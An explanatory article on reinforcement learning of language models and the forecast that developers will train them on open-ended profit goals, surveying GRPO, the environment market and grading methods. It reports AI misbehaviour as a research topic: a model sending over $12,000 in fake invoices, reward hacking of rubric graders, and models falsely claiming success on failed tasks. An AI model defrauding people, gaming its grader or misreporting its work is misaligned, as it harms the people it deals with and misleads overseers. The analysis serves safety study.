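# Will AI models be trained to do open-ended economic work? Evidence and forecasts

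## What change in AI training is being forecast?

In reinforcement learning (RL), an AI model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and software changes the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first used RL at large scale on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. They now also use it on office work such as spreadsheets and customer records. The forecast is that they will go on to train models on open-ended economic goals. The clearest example is an instruction to run a business and make as much money as possible, where the model chooses how to do it and the job never counts as finished.

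The forecast matters for AI safety because money, access and influence help with almost any open-ended goal, so a model rewarded for long-run profit may also learn to seek power. Fraud can also raise a bank balance as much as a fair sale does, so rewarding a model for a higher balance could teach it either one.

The current wave of RL began with o1, which OpenAI released in preview in September 2024. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe o1's training material as maths and coding problems with verifiable answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 solved 74% of the problems on that year's AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Accuracy kept rising as OpenAI put more computing power into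 RL. OpenAI did not describe its algorithm in the announcement, so outsiders have learned how such training works largely from openly published research. The best-known example is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that RL alone raised a model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### One round of training

Barber and Denain use the example of making a pivot table that shows revenue by region from a raw dataset. The model receives a written instruction, called a prompt. It works in an environment, here a copy of Excel, which determines what actions the model can take (clicking a cell, typing a formula) and what happens after each one. The model acts, sees the result and acts again until it submits a table. This whole sequence is one attempt, or "rollout". A grader then compares the table with a reference solution and assigns a numerical reward, which might be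 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Before the next round, training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how likely the model is to produce each next piece of text.

The grader can be a program, a person or another model. The practitioner's handbook *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes training against a learned grader that judges taste from training against a program such as a unit test. DeepSeek used fixed rules to grade maths and code because it had found learned graders prone to reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

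### The group-relative calculation

A reward of 1 does not settle how much the model should change. Success on an easy task is no surprise, while a rare success on a hard one is worth a lot of attention. The software needs a baseline, and an older method, PPO, gets one by training a second model of about the same size to predict the score. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek's researchers dropped the second model. They had the first model attempt the same prompt many times and used the group's average as the baseline. They named the method Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, and its central formula is short:

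advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how far the rewards spread around their mean. The update makes an attempt's text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Other terms in the method limit how far the model can drift. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that the advantage depends only on how an attempt compares with other attempts at the same prompt.

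Suppose the model makes 64 attempts, the number in DeepSeekMath, and 2 succeed. With rewards of 1 and 0, the mean is 2/64, or about 0.031. The standard deviation is the square root of 0.031 × 0.969, about 0.174. A success therefore gets (1 − 0.031) ÷ 0.174, or about +5.6, and a failure gets (0 − 0.031) ÷ 0.174, or about −0.18. Each success weighs 31 times as much as each failure. Other groups of 64 come out like this:

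| Successes out of 64 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none occurred | 0 |
| 2 | +5.57 | −0.18 |
| 32 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 62 | +0.18 | −5.57 |
| 64 | 0 | none occurred |

When all the scores are equal, every reward equals the mean, so the top of the fraction and the standard deviation are both zero. Strictly, the formula is then undefined, but in practice the group contributes nothing to the update, whether it holds sixty-four perfect answers or sixty-four failures. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls this a "silent group". *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open training system, proposes sampling extra prompts and throwing out those on which the attempts all succeed or all fail.

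This is why people who build training tasks care so much about difficulty. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2 or 3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. If a model succeeds on average once in 32 tries, and the tries are independent, a group of 64 will contain no success about 13% of the time, and a group of 16, the size DeepSeek used for R1, will contain none about 60% of the time.

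The formula works just as well with dollars as with rewards of 0 and 1. If four attempts at a simulated business end with $400, $500, $600 and $2,500, the mean is $1,000, the standard deviation is about $869, and the advantages are −0.69, −0.58, −0.46 and +1.73. The software needs only differences between attempts, not a right answer. A puzzle stops being useful once the model solves it every time, because the rewards no longer differ. This is less likely to happen with a simulated business, since one plan can nearly always earn more than another.

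The training method can reward bad decisions. If all four attempts lose money, the one that loses least gets the highest advantage, and an easy way to lose little is to do nothing. The basic version of GRPO also gives every part of an attempt the same advantage, so in a profitable year a foolish refund gets as much credit as the purchasing decisions that made the money.

### Four kinds of task

The kinds of task used to train AI models are forecast to change. The simplest kind is a puzzle with a verifiable answer. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the example of finding the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. A program can compare the model's final line with the correct answer, (√(4a − 3) − 1)/2, and the reward doesn't depend on how the model got there.

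A workplace task is a bounded piece of paid work with a specified product. The pivot table is an example, because an office would pay for it and the task's writer can specify in advance what a correct table contains. Much office work is harder to grade, since a report can be good in many ways, but the model still has to hand in a specified product. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, uses tasks of this kind.

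In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year, starting with $500. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and handles refunds. According to the prompt, only the bank balance at the end of the year counts. This makes the task easier to score than a report, because a program can read a bank balance as reliably as it can check algebra. But the task has no correct final balance and no list of steps for reaching one.

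The remaining kind is a real business run for profit. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer and 72 hours to "make as much money as possible". They used real money and emailed real people. The group calculation is harder to do with a real business than with a simulation, which can restart 64 times from the same point, because 64 copies of a shop in the same market would interfere with each other.

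A task's economic value, length and open-endedness are separate properties, although all three seem to increase from the puzzle to the real business. Updating a customer record is worth paying for, but it takes minutes and has one right outcome. A hard proof may take days to find, yet a proof-checking program will either accept or reject it. Writing the funniest limerick you can is as open-ended as anything in business, but it is short and has almost no economic value.

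A task can be very long and open-ended without having any direct economic value. In Vending-Bench 2, for example, the customers and money are simulated, but a model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (word fragments) in a run. By comparison, DeepSeek capped each answer in R1's training at 65,536 tokens or fewer.

A task can be economically valuable and still be narrowly specified. A developer could train a model on every kind of spreadsheet, report and expense claim in the economy without telling it to make money. Proof that developers train on valuable work therefore supports the first part of the forecast, that training will expand to office work, but leaves open whether models will be trained to make a profit.

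### Testing, training and deployment

Much of what people know about AI models and business comes from tests, in which someone runs the model and records its score without changing its weights. In training, the score is used to change the weights. In deployment, a customer uses the model to do a task. Evidence about one of these is only indirect evidence about the others, partly because the same materials can be used for more than one.

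Barber and Denain found three uses for the environments that startups sell to AI developers: RL, benchmarking, and supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded examples of good work. An employee of one startup guessed that requests for RL were 10 or 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks. But sellers do not always know how customers use the environments. One founder thought it would be "pretty hard to answer" how much customers used them for RL and how much for producing examples to imitate.

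A better test score does not show that a developer trained for the test. *DeepSeekMath* reports that RL only on questions related to two English-language maths benchmarks raised a model's score on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, from 84.6% to 88.8%, though the model had seen Chinese problems earlier in training. Similarly, a model may get better at running a simulated shop because it practised coding or keeping track of long jobs, even if it never trained on running a shop.

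Deployment doesn't reliably show that a model was trained to do economic work either. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco boutique where an AI agent named Luna handles hiring, inventory and pricing. The shop is partly an experiment and partly a deployment, since it has real customers. Running it doesn't change the model unless someone collects the records and trains on them. A company could also train a model on simulated profit to improve its planning, then deploy it only as a coding assistant.

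Tests still provide some evidence about training. Vending-Bench 2 already has a prompt, an environment and a grader, so a developer who wanted to train on something like it would only need to add a way to run repeated attempts and update the model. This shows that such training is possible to set up, but not that anyone does it.

The update would also make the behaviour in these trials matter more. During the Bottleneck Labs experiment, one model, Qwen 3.8, billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices, and the model's weights did not change. If the same thing had happened in a training run with the bank balance as the reward, and a few of the strangers had paid, that attempt could have earned a higher reward than the others in its group. The update would then have made the model more likely to send fake invoices.

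## What training environments are AI developers buying and building?

To train a model on a kind of work, a developer needs an environment and a supply of tasks. Developers buy many of these from other companies, so the market is a rough guide to what models are trained on. More precise information is scarce because most sellers work under exclusive contracts and developers seldom describe what they buy.

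Much of what outsiders know comes from an interview study by Barber and Denain, which Epoch AI published in early 2026. They spoke to nine people on calls and got written answers from nine more. The participants, who are anonymous, worked at environment startups, leading AI developers and "neolabs" (newer, smaller developers such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool). Many of the quotes come from startup founders, and those who sell copies of office software have a financial interest in predicting that demand for them will grow. However, a researcher at a neolab confirmed what the founders said about prices.

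### Mathematics, code and office work

Mathematics tasks are easy to produce because many need only a question and a correct answer, with no environment. But one person told Barber and Denain that maths "might be shrinking", and a founder said that training on it does less to improve a model's other abilities.

Code is still in great demand. Kourabi and Patel (2026) rank coding environments above all other kinds in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They believe buyers have acquired defunct startups just for their private code.

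Old code is valuable for training because it often comes with tests that can grade a model's work. When programmers fix a bug, they may save the fix with tests that fail without it and pass with it. Kourabi and Patel describe how a public project called SWE-rebench used such tests to collect coding tasks. It started with about 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed on the code-sharing site GitHub. Software rebuilt each project and ran the tests before and after the change. It kept a task only if at least one test failed beforehand, all the failing tests passed afterwards and nothing else broke. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than one in twenty. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a similar number of coding tasks from GitHub (24,667).

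Offices have no such archive of tasks with tests attached, so someone has to write each task and work out how to grade it. Even so, Barber and Denain found that "enterprise workflows" were a major growth area. The term covers routine work in a company's software, such as filing an expense report, making slides from a brief or updating a customer record. One founder expected demand for them to "explode this year", because AI developers look for tasks that are both valuable and quantifiable. Nobody quoted in the study mentions training on profit, although it is also valuable and quantifiable.

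Tasks are also getting longer. One founder said coding environments used to contain a bug and some tests, and now contain GitHub, a code editor and Linear, a program for tracking a team's work. Another thought "long horizon" tasks were the future, and described an agent that works through several tabs and browsers before submitting something. Such a task could take far longer than fixing a bug, but it still ends with a submission.

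### What a developer gets for its money

An environment for office work is often a copy of a program or website. One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, which finance professionals use to look up market data. The model might have to find the five-year compound annual growth rate for each company on a list. If a company's revenue rose from $100 million to $161 million over five years, the answer is (161 ÷ 100)^(1/5) − 1, or 10% a year. The grader only has to compare the model's figures with the correct ones. In a copy of Airbnb, the model might look for the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates.

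Software can reset a copy of a website between attempts, and an agent's mistakes there cost nobody any money. Real websites may also keep agents out. Amazon, for example, has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping tool.

The cheapest copies of websites imitate only the interface. According to Kourabi and Patel, sellers hire overseas programmers to mock up sites such as DoorDash and Uber Eats, and AI developers train agents to navigate them. Other sellers copy more complicated products, including Gmail, the messaging program Slack and the customer-records software Salesforce. They can also link these copies, so that a model halfway through a coding job might get a Slack message asking for a different feature. Quality varies a lot. One researcher at an AI developer complained to Barber and Denain that sellers use AI to throw together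 buggy website copies that are useless for training.

A single copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often has just one. Much of the effort for office work therefore goes into writing tasks, and sellers hire people who know the job. Kourabi and Patel report that these contractors typically work for at least three months. They design tasks, write expected solutions and specify what should earn a reward. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a San Francisco startup that pays professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. Plato covers customer support, finance, accounting, human resources and healthcare administration. Unlike a reward based only on profit, its checks cover how an agent reached a result as well as the result itself, including whether the agent followed the rules.

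Finance shows how hard these tasks have become. Halluminate, a startup with nine employees, tests models on financial work and builds environments around what they get wrong. In August 2026 it released a test of the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) reports that deal professionals wrote the 88 tasks from anonymised private-equity transactions, and that the best of seven leading models averaged 51%. In one task, an agent had to mark up a statement of work, the document that sets out what a contractor will deliver. The agent was given 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The deal terms kept changing, so it had to find the latest instructions and leave alone the provisions that were meant to stay. Across the test, models missed required changes and relied on information that later messages had replaced.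 The statement-of-work task is difficult, but it is still a workplace task that ends in one document.

Some sellers want real company records to build from. micro1, a San Francisco training company, plans to spend $1 billion over 12 months buying and licensing them, with money from Citi and Hercules Capital. It wants internal documents, customer records, project histories and accounts of how teams make decisions, according to *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026). It offers more than $100,000 for a qualifying partnership and more than $1 million for unusual proprietary data. This budget for raw material is separate from the $1 billion that Anthropic reportedly discussed spending on environments.

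Google also won an auction for the emails, chats and documents of Spirit Airlines, which had gone bankrupt, with a bid of $10 million (Bomey, 2026, *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*). Google plans to use them to improve its AI models, which could mean building environments or something else, such as training on the text directly. micro1 then offered $12.5 million for the same records, according to *Little-known AI startup Micro1 tries to trump Google's bid* (Shao, 2026). An airline's files would be a good source of realistic office tasks, and they also record thousands of decisions about how to run a business.

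### The sellers

Kourabi and Patel reported more than 35 companies selling environments in January 2026. Nearly all were young, with fewer than 20 employees and no more than three main customers. Mechanize, whose stated aim is to automate all work, focused on software engineering. Bespoke Labs builds simulated companies with codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads, according to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*. Prime Intellect is unusual in publishing environments openly. Its Environments Hub has more than 2,500 environments from over 400 contributors, which it says cover subjects including science, cybersecurity and data analysis.

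Fleet, which sells copies of business apps, is one of the fastest-growing sellers of training environments. A person with knowledge of its fundraising told The Information, a technology news outlet, that its annualised revenue had grown from $1 million in late 2025 to more than $60 million. Fleet calculates annualised revenue by multiplying its latest quarter's revenue by four, so it took in about $15 million in the quarter behind the larger figure.

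These startups compete with older data companies. Mercor, Surge, Turing and Handshake used to sell mainly data that people had labelled or written, and now sell environments too. One founder told Barber and Denain that the older companies' advantage is that "they have the guys". This matters because the hard part of the business is getting large numbers of good tasks out of contractors. A neolab researcher said that someone has to motivate the contractors, check their work and make sure they aren't using a language model to do it.

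In July 2026 Mercor acquired Deeptune, which had copied hundreds of business applications over two years (Riley, 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). Mercor already had a network of more than five million experts to write tasks and rubrics, and now it also makes the software in which models attempt those tasks. Lazarus (2026), in *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, writes that customers such as Anthropic and OpenAI now need complete replicas of business software. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, argues that models can learn almost any task that someone can define and score, and that the limit is now a shortage of environments. He has a commercial interest in this claim because Mercor sells environments, but the interviewees at neolabs also complained that environments were difficult to scale up.

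| Company | What it sells | Money reported in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke Labs | Simulated firms | $40 million raised, including an earlier seed round | Dina |
| Deeptune | Copies of Excel, Salesforce and Slack | $43 million raised in March; bought by Mercor in July | Riley |
| Fleet | Copies of business apps | In talks to raise at least $50 million, at a value of about $750 million | The Information |
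| Halluminate | Financial work | $30 million raised; annualised revenue in the mid-eight figures | Shao |
| Patronus AI | Simulations for testing agents | $50 million raised in June | Stanciuc |
| Plato | Simulated office jobs | $16 million raised | Stanciuc |
| Mercor | Experts, tasks, rubrics and copies of software | Annualised revenue of $2 billion in June | Lazarus |

Funding rounds mostly show what investors expect. Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have put their own money into Bespoke Labs and Halluminate, and they may know more than most investors. Halluminate's chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Shao that four of the five top American developers of closed models are paying customers, and that the company's revenue figure counts only work it has already delivered and been paid for.

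### The buyers and their own teams

Developers buy environments in different ways. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. They suggest it wants many sellers to compete so that prices fall. They believe OpenAI uses fewer suppliers but spends more on data overall. OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies for ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. Research teams at Google DeepMind buy separately, mostly environments for coding and for operating a computer.

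Chinese developers buy environments too. Kourabi and Patel think that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that such environments contributed a lot to the abilities of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. They also attribute the improvements that companies advertise in their models' work on spreadsheets or slides directly to more RL. They are inferring this from outside the companies, but it fits what sellers offer.

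Developers also build environments themselves. One founder told Barber and Denain that there had been "substantially more in-housing" recently. A developer that builds in-house avoids paying a supplier's margin and keeps its training priorities secret. OpenAI is assembling its own team to produce human data, and xAI has hired "AI tutors" from the start. Google has little need for copies of office software because it owns Docs, Sheets and Gmail and can see how people use them.

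Secrecy matters a great deal to these companies. Scale AI was once one of their largest data suppliers, with revenue above $1.4 billion in 2024. According to Kourabi and Patel, several developers mostly stopped hiring it after its deal with Meta, because Meta might have learned which data they most wanted. Scale still sells some data. Shao reports that in February 2026 the company said nearly half of its new data-training projects involved RL environments.

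Software companies can help make environments for their own products. Barber and Denain point to Anthropic's partnership with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and to OpenAI's work with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. They think the partners probably help create environments or tasks, but the details are not public. Some software companies now train their own models. Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence* reports that Ramp, which makes financial software, trained a small model called FastAsk to find information in spreadsheets, and that FastAsk was 4% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 at this task and 27% faster.

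### What a billion dollars would buy

Several people told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. A complicated software engineering task can cost $20,000, but this is rare. Kourabi and Patel put a simple website copy at about $20,000, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a product as complex as Slack. If a developer spent $1 billion on just one of these things, it would get:

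| Purchase | Price of each | Number for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks at the low end | $200 | 5,000,000 |
| Tasks at the high end | $2,000 | 500,000 |
| Simple website copies | $20,000 | 50,000 |
| Faithful copies of complex products | $300,000 | about 3,300 |

An office task needs software to run in. If a developer pays $300,000 for a copy of Slack and $1,000 each for 300 tasks that use it, the package costs $600,000, or $2,000 per task. At that price, $1 billion would buy about 1,670 packages containing 500,000 tasks in total, around 20 times as many tasks as DeepSeek took from GitHub for V3.2.

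Two founders separately told Barber and Denain that an exclusive deal costs four or five times as much as one that lets the seller supply other developers. If the usual prices are for shared tasks, exclusive tasks would cost between $800 and $10,000 each, and $1 billion would buy between 100,000 and 1.25 million of them.

Developers also have to pay for the computing power used in training. Mechanize estimates that this costs about $2,400 per task during RL, which is more than most tasks cost to buy. With computing included, a $200 task costs $2,600 and a $2,000 task costs $4,400, so a tenfold difference in price becomes a difference of only about 1.7 times in total cost. If a developer discovers that a task is faulty only after training on it, the $2,000 tasks are the better buy as long as they are at least 1.7 times as likely to work. This helps explain why interviewees cared so much about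 quality, and especially about reward hacking.

The estimate comes from a company that sells tasks, and a high estimate of computing costs makes its prices look reasonable. Kourabi and Patel write that a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for "a trivial cost", although they are comparing it with biology experiments that can cost thousands of dollars each. At $2,400 for 64 attempts, each attempt would cost $37.50. That is plausible for an agent that works for hours but far too much for a short maths problem, so the average probably covers a wide range of costs.

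If Mechanize is roughly right, no developer would spend $1 billion on the cheapest tasks. That sum would buy five million of them, and training on them would take $12 billion of computing. This is about a third more than Anthropic's computing and infrastructure bill for the first half of 2026, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The same $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, and training on those would take a more manageable $1.2 billion of computing.

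Developers also have to keep buying new tasks as models master the old ones. One interviewee suggested dropping a task once models pass it around 70% of the time. Wu, of Halluminate, estimates that his company's environments have to double in complexity every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models, roughly a three- to fourfold increase each year. He counts longer attempts, harder reasoning and more files as added complexity. A faithful copy of Excel might last for years, but its tasks would need constant replacement.

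### Did Anthropic spend that much?

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. Barber and Denain repeat this figure in their study. Anthropic's actual spending could have been much higher or lower.

*RL Environments for Agentic AI* (2026), published in January by the venture capital firm Wing VC, gives a far lower estimate. It puts Anthropic's spending at "tens of millions annually" and predicts that this will grow three to five times into 2026. If "tens of millions" means $10 million to $90 million, the predicted spending is between $30 million and $450 million. Even the top of that range is less than half the amount Anthropic reportedly discussed.

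The two figures cover different things. Wing VC estimated what Anthropic paid outside companies that specialise in coding and computer use, where a model operates software much as a person would. The Information reported a plan for RL environments in general. That plan may have included work by Anthropic's own staff, or big contracts with firms such as Surge and Mercor, in which case both figures could be right. Wing also led an investment round in Bespoke Labs, which gives it a reason to exaggerate demand. That might explain its growth forecast, but it hardly explains why its starting figure is so low.

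Later revenue figures suggest that the market grew faster than Wing VC expected. Fleet and Halluminate together now take in about $110 million a year, if Halluminate's "mid-eight figures" means about $50 million. Fleet's revenue grew sixtyfold in less than a year. But Wing VC was estimating only one customer's spending, and both companies could have several customers.

The larger data companies have far more revenue, but much of it is for other work. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* gives Mercor's gross revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, with about 91% of it, or nearly $560 million, coming from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. These customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimates that Mercor's annualised gross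 revenue reached $3 billion by the end of October. Kourabi and Patel believed in January that Surge was taking in close to $1 billion a year.

None of these totals separates environments from the companies' other sales. Butcher (2026) reports in *This startup pivoted from EdTech into AI, and just hit $100M ARR* that OOAK, a French startup, has reached $100 million in annualised revenue from selling "real-world training data" to leading developers, but that figure doesn't separate out environments either. The developers as a group could easily be spending more than $1 billion a year on environments and the human work that goes into them. Whether Anthropic alone spends that much depends on how much of the human work one counts.

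Even $1 billion would be small compared with what AI developers spend on computing. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. For Anthropic, $1 billion would be about 6% of a year's spending on computing and infrastructure at the early 2026 rate. So cost alone is unlikely to stop a developer from expanding into another kind of work.

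### Is anyone selling a profit goal?

The market for training environments is good evidence that training has spread to office work. Sellers offer simulated jobs in accounting, customer support and finance, and leading developers buy them. In one publicly known case, Prime Intellect says it worked with the chip company Nvidia to make 2,500 tasks for training an Nvidia model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, on long office workflows. This is better evidence than a funding round because it connects office tasks with the training of a particular model.

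In July 2026 Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL* brought together a much larger collection of about 365,000 tasks from 23 existing datasets. Around 198,000 involve software engineering and 28,600 involve typing commands into a computer terminal. The other 137,600 or so are search problems, such as answering biomedical questions from research papers or compiling a table from the web. The collection has no separate category for office work or for running a business.

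Prime Intellect gathered the tasks from open research datasets, so the collection doesn't show what the leading developers train on. Researchers tend to publish tasks that they can collect and grade automatically, whereas a developer that wants accounting tasks has to commission them and won't publish them afterwards. Many of the tasks were also faulty before cleaning. In one set of 4,703 coding tasks, only 2,232 remained after the company's checks, which removed those that a model could pass without changing any code. The collection shows that coding and search tasks are still much easier to produce in bulk than office tasks. The 2,500 office tasks that Prime Intellect produced with Nvidia equal less than 1% of the collection's size.

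There is much less evidence of training models to make a profit. The tasks that sellers and interviewees describe in any detail end in a spreadsheet, a set of figures, a marked-up contract or some other specified product. micro1 comes a little closer, since it wants its environments to reflect "incomplete information, competing priorities and exceptions that require judgment", but a specified task such as handling an insurance claim can involve all of these. Wing VC goes further, arguing that training agents for long white-collar jobs will require "rewards tied to business outcomes". This is an investor's view of where the market should go, and the outcomes it gives as examples are lower risk, correct accounts and better decisions rather than profit.

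To reward a model for making a profit, a developer would need more than copies of business software. A copy of Salesforce can record a sale, but it has no customers who might decide to buy. The developer would have to add simulated buyers, suppliers and perhaps competitors that respond sensibly to what the model does. Andon Labs had to build simulated suppliers and customers for its vending-machine test. A company that already owned good copies of email, accounting and sales software would still have a head start, because it could reuse them with a different grader.

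Sales figures for training environments would probably not show whether developers are training models to make a profit. Sellers often don't know how customers use their environments, and a customer that changed the grader would not need to tell them. A developer that considered profit training commercially sensitive would also have good reason to build the environment in-house. This might not cost much, since a business simulation can stay useful for much longer than an office task. A developer with a billion-dollar budget could pay for a few such simulations with almost no change in its total spending.

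## How can work without one right answer be scored?

To train a model on office work, a developer has to turn each attempt into a number. A program can check the final state of the software the model used. A grader can mark the work against a rubric or compare two pieces of work, or the developer can wait for a later result such as revenue. Each method requires less agreement in advance about what good work looks like than the one before.

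### Checking the final state

Zapier sells software that connects business applications. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026), written by two of its employees, describes a test in which an agent works in simulated versions of 47 applications. The grader checks only the records the agent leaves behind.

Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an agent has to mark a deal with Meridian Corp as won and announce it to the right people. The customer database contains three companies with nearly the same name. The deal is worth €120,000, and a spreadsheet lists an old exchange rate of 1.10 and a newer one of 1.30, so the right figure is $156,000. The rules about whom to tell are in an email that the agent has to find. When the agent stops, a program makes six checks. One is that the right deal is marked as won, two are that particular teams were sent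 an email with the correct details, and three are that other teams were sent no announcement. Without the last three, an agent could pass by emailing the whole company.

This method measures whether the job got done, regardless of how. The checks cost almost nothing to run because they don't need a model or a person, and they give the same result every time. Most of the expense is in building the applications and writing the tasks. Zapier used AI models to generate the tasks, and its staff could inspect only samples of them. To test whether the tasks were possible, the staff wrote hints about which functions to call. With the hints, even a small model such as Claude Haiku scored around 80% to 100%.

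State checks miss anything that doesn't end up in a record. If a task requires judgement, such as deciding whether a potential customer is promising, the agent has to enter its decision in a field. The program compares exact strings of text, so an email could be rude or confusing and still pass if it contained the right details. Microsoft partly addresses this in its ThinkingBox tests by asking a model one narrow question, such as whether the agent told a customer that a room preference was not guaranteed.

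AutomationBench also does not score what the agent says about its own work. In the failures that Shepard and Salimans studied, Anthropic's Opus wrongly reported success 72% of the time, GPT-5.4 84% and Gemini 91%. If a developer based the reward on the final state alone, an agent that failed and admitted it would get the same zero as one that failed and claimed success.

Models have become much better at these tasks. The best score was 9.9% in April 2026, and by early December the best scores ranged from 43% in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations, though changes to the test may account for some of the rise. Researchers also train models for this kind of work. *AssetForge* (2026), a paper on producing training tasks for business agents, uses AutomationBench's 600 public tasks as its test and reports no overlap between them and the training data.

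### Marking against a rubric

A program can't check a legal memo by looking up a record, but the memo can be scored against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026 with more than 1,200 tasks and 75,000 such criteria, or about 60 per task. One task, described by LawNext (2026), concerns the purchase of a software company for $458 million. The agent has to find contract clauses that a change of ownership would trigger, assess the risks and draft a memo for the board. The rubric for this task has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues planted in the documents.

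A language model judges the work against each criterion, and the work passes only if it meets all of them. Harvey's reason is that one missed risk could ruin a deal, so a memo that catches eight out of ten serious risks isn't 80% useful.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, the model met 89% of criteria on average but passed only 9.6% of tasks. If it had an independent 89% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all 56 criteria in the median task only about 0.15% of the time (0.89 to the power of 56). Even on the shortest rubric, which has 23 criteria, it would pass only about 7% of the time. So the missed criteria must be concentrated in some tasks, while in others the model meets every one.

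Newer models do better. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), a November run on 120 private tasks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon led, meeting 96.3% of criteria and passing 27.1% of tasks.

A rubric can assess things that a state check can't, such as whether a memo recommends sensible next steps, but it covers only what its writer thought to list. *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, run by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, also checks for false statements that would mislead a reader on an important point. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of criteria, the highest share among the top 15 entries, but averaged 1.68 such errors per task. OpenAI's Astra for Law met 94.4% and averaged 0.03 errors. An answer with even one serious error gets no credit for the task, so Astra for Law scored 20.8% and Muse Spark 8.9%.

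Rubrics cost more than state checks because experts have to write them and a model has to apply them. For 64 attempts at a task with 56 criteria, the grader must make 3,584 judgments, or twice as many with the two judges Vals AI uses. Judging many criteria at once can save money. The attempts can be expensive too. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 took about 22 minutes and cost about $50.90 per task. At that price, 64 attempts would cost about $3,300, though a developer would pay less to run its own model.

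Rubrics and graders can also contain mistakes. Harvey removed 17 criteria from the private tasks because no answer could satisfy them. Vals AI found that the grading software was dropping tracked changes from Word documents, so the judges couldn't see the edits that some tasks asked for.

### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that a verifiable reward is a special case of a rubric, with only one criterion. With more criteria, a simple version of the reward is:

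reward = points for the criteria met ÷ total points available

*Agent-R²* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of reward to train a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on office work. The team created 4,000 tasks from web text, public files and a list of occupational activities. Each task had an average of 2.5 files and about 15 criteria. The model first learned to imitate Claude Opus 4.5 on 3,000 of the tasks, then trained with RL on the other 1,000. Another model looked at images of the finished documents and awarded points, and an attempt that produced no file got zero.

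The small model's score on GDPval rose from 32.4% to 45.3% after imitation and to 51.0% after RL. A model with nearly 60 times as many parameters scored 48.0%. Pan and colleagues used rubrics and a model grader in both training and testing, so their model may partly have learned to satisfy that kind of grader. Its score on OfficeQA, which asks questions about a collection of documents, rose from 2.2% to 14.8%, which suggests that it also got better at reading documents.

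Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how much of the improvement in such training is real. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. They ran each training twice, changing only the grader from a weak one (GPT-4o-mini) to a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). As a check, three leading models that played no part in the training regraded the answers.

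Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the grader had just started to credit and measured the share of this new credit that all three checking models rejected. With the weak grader, the share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, so by the end most of the new credit was undeserved. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

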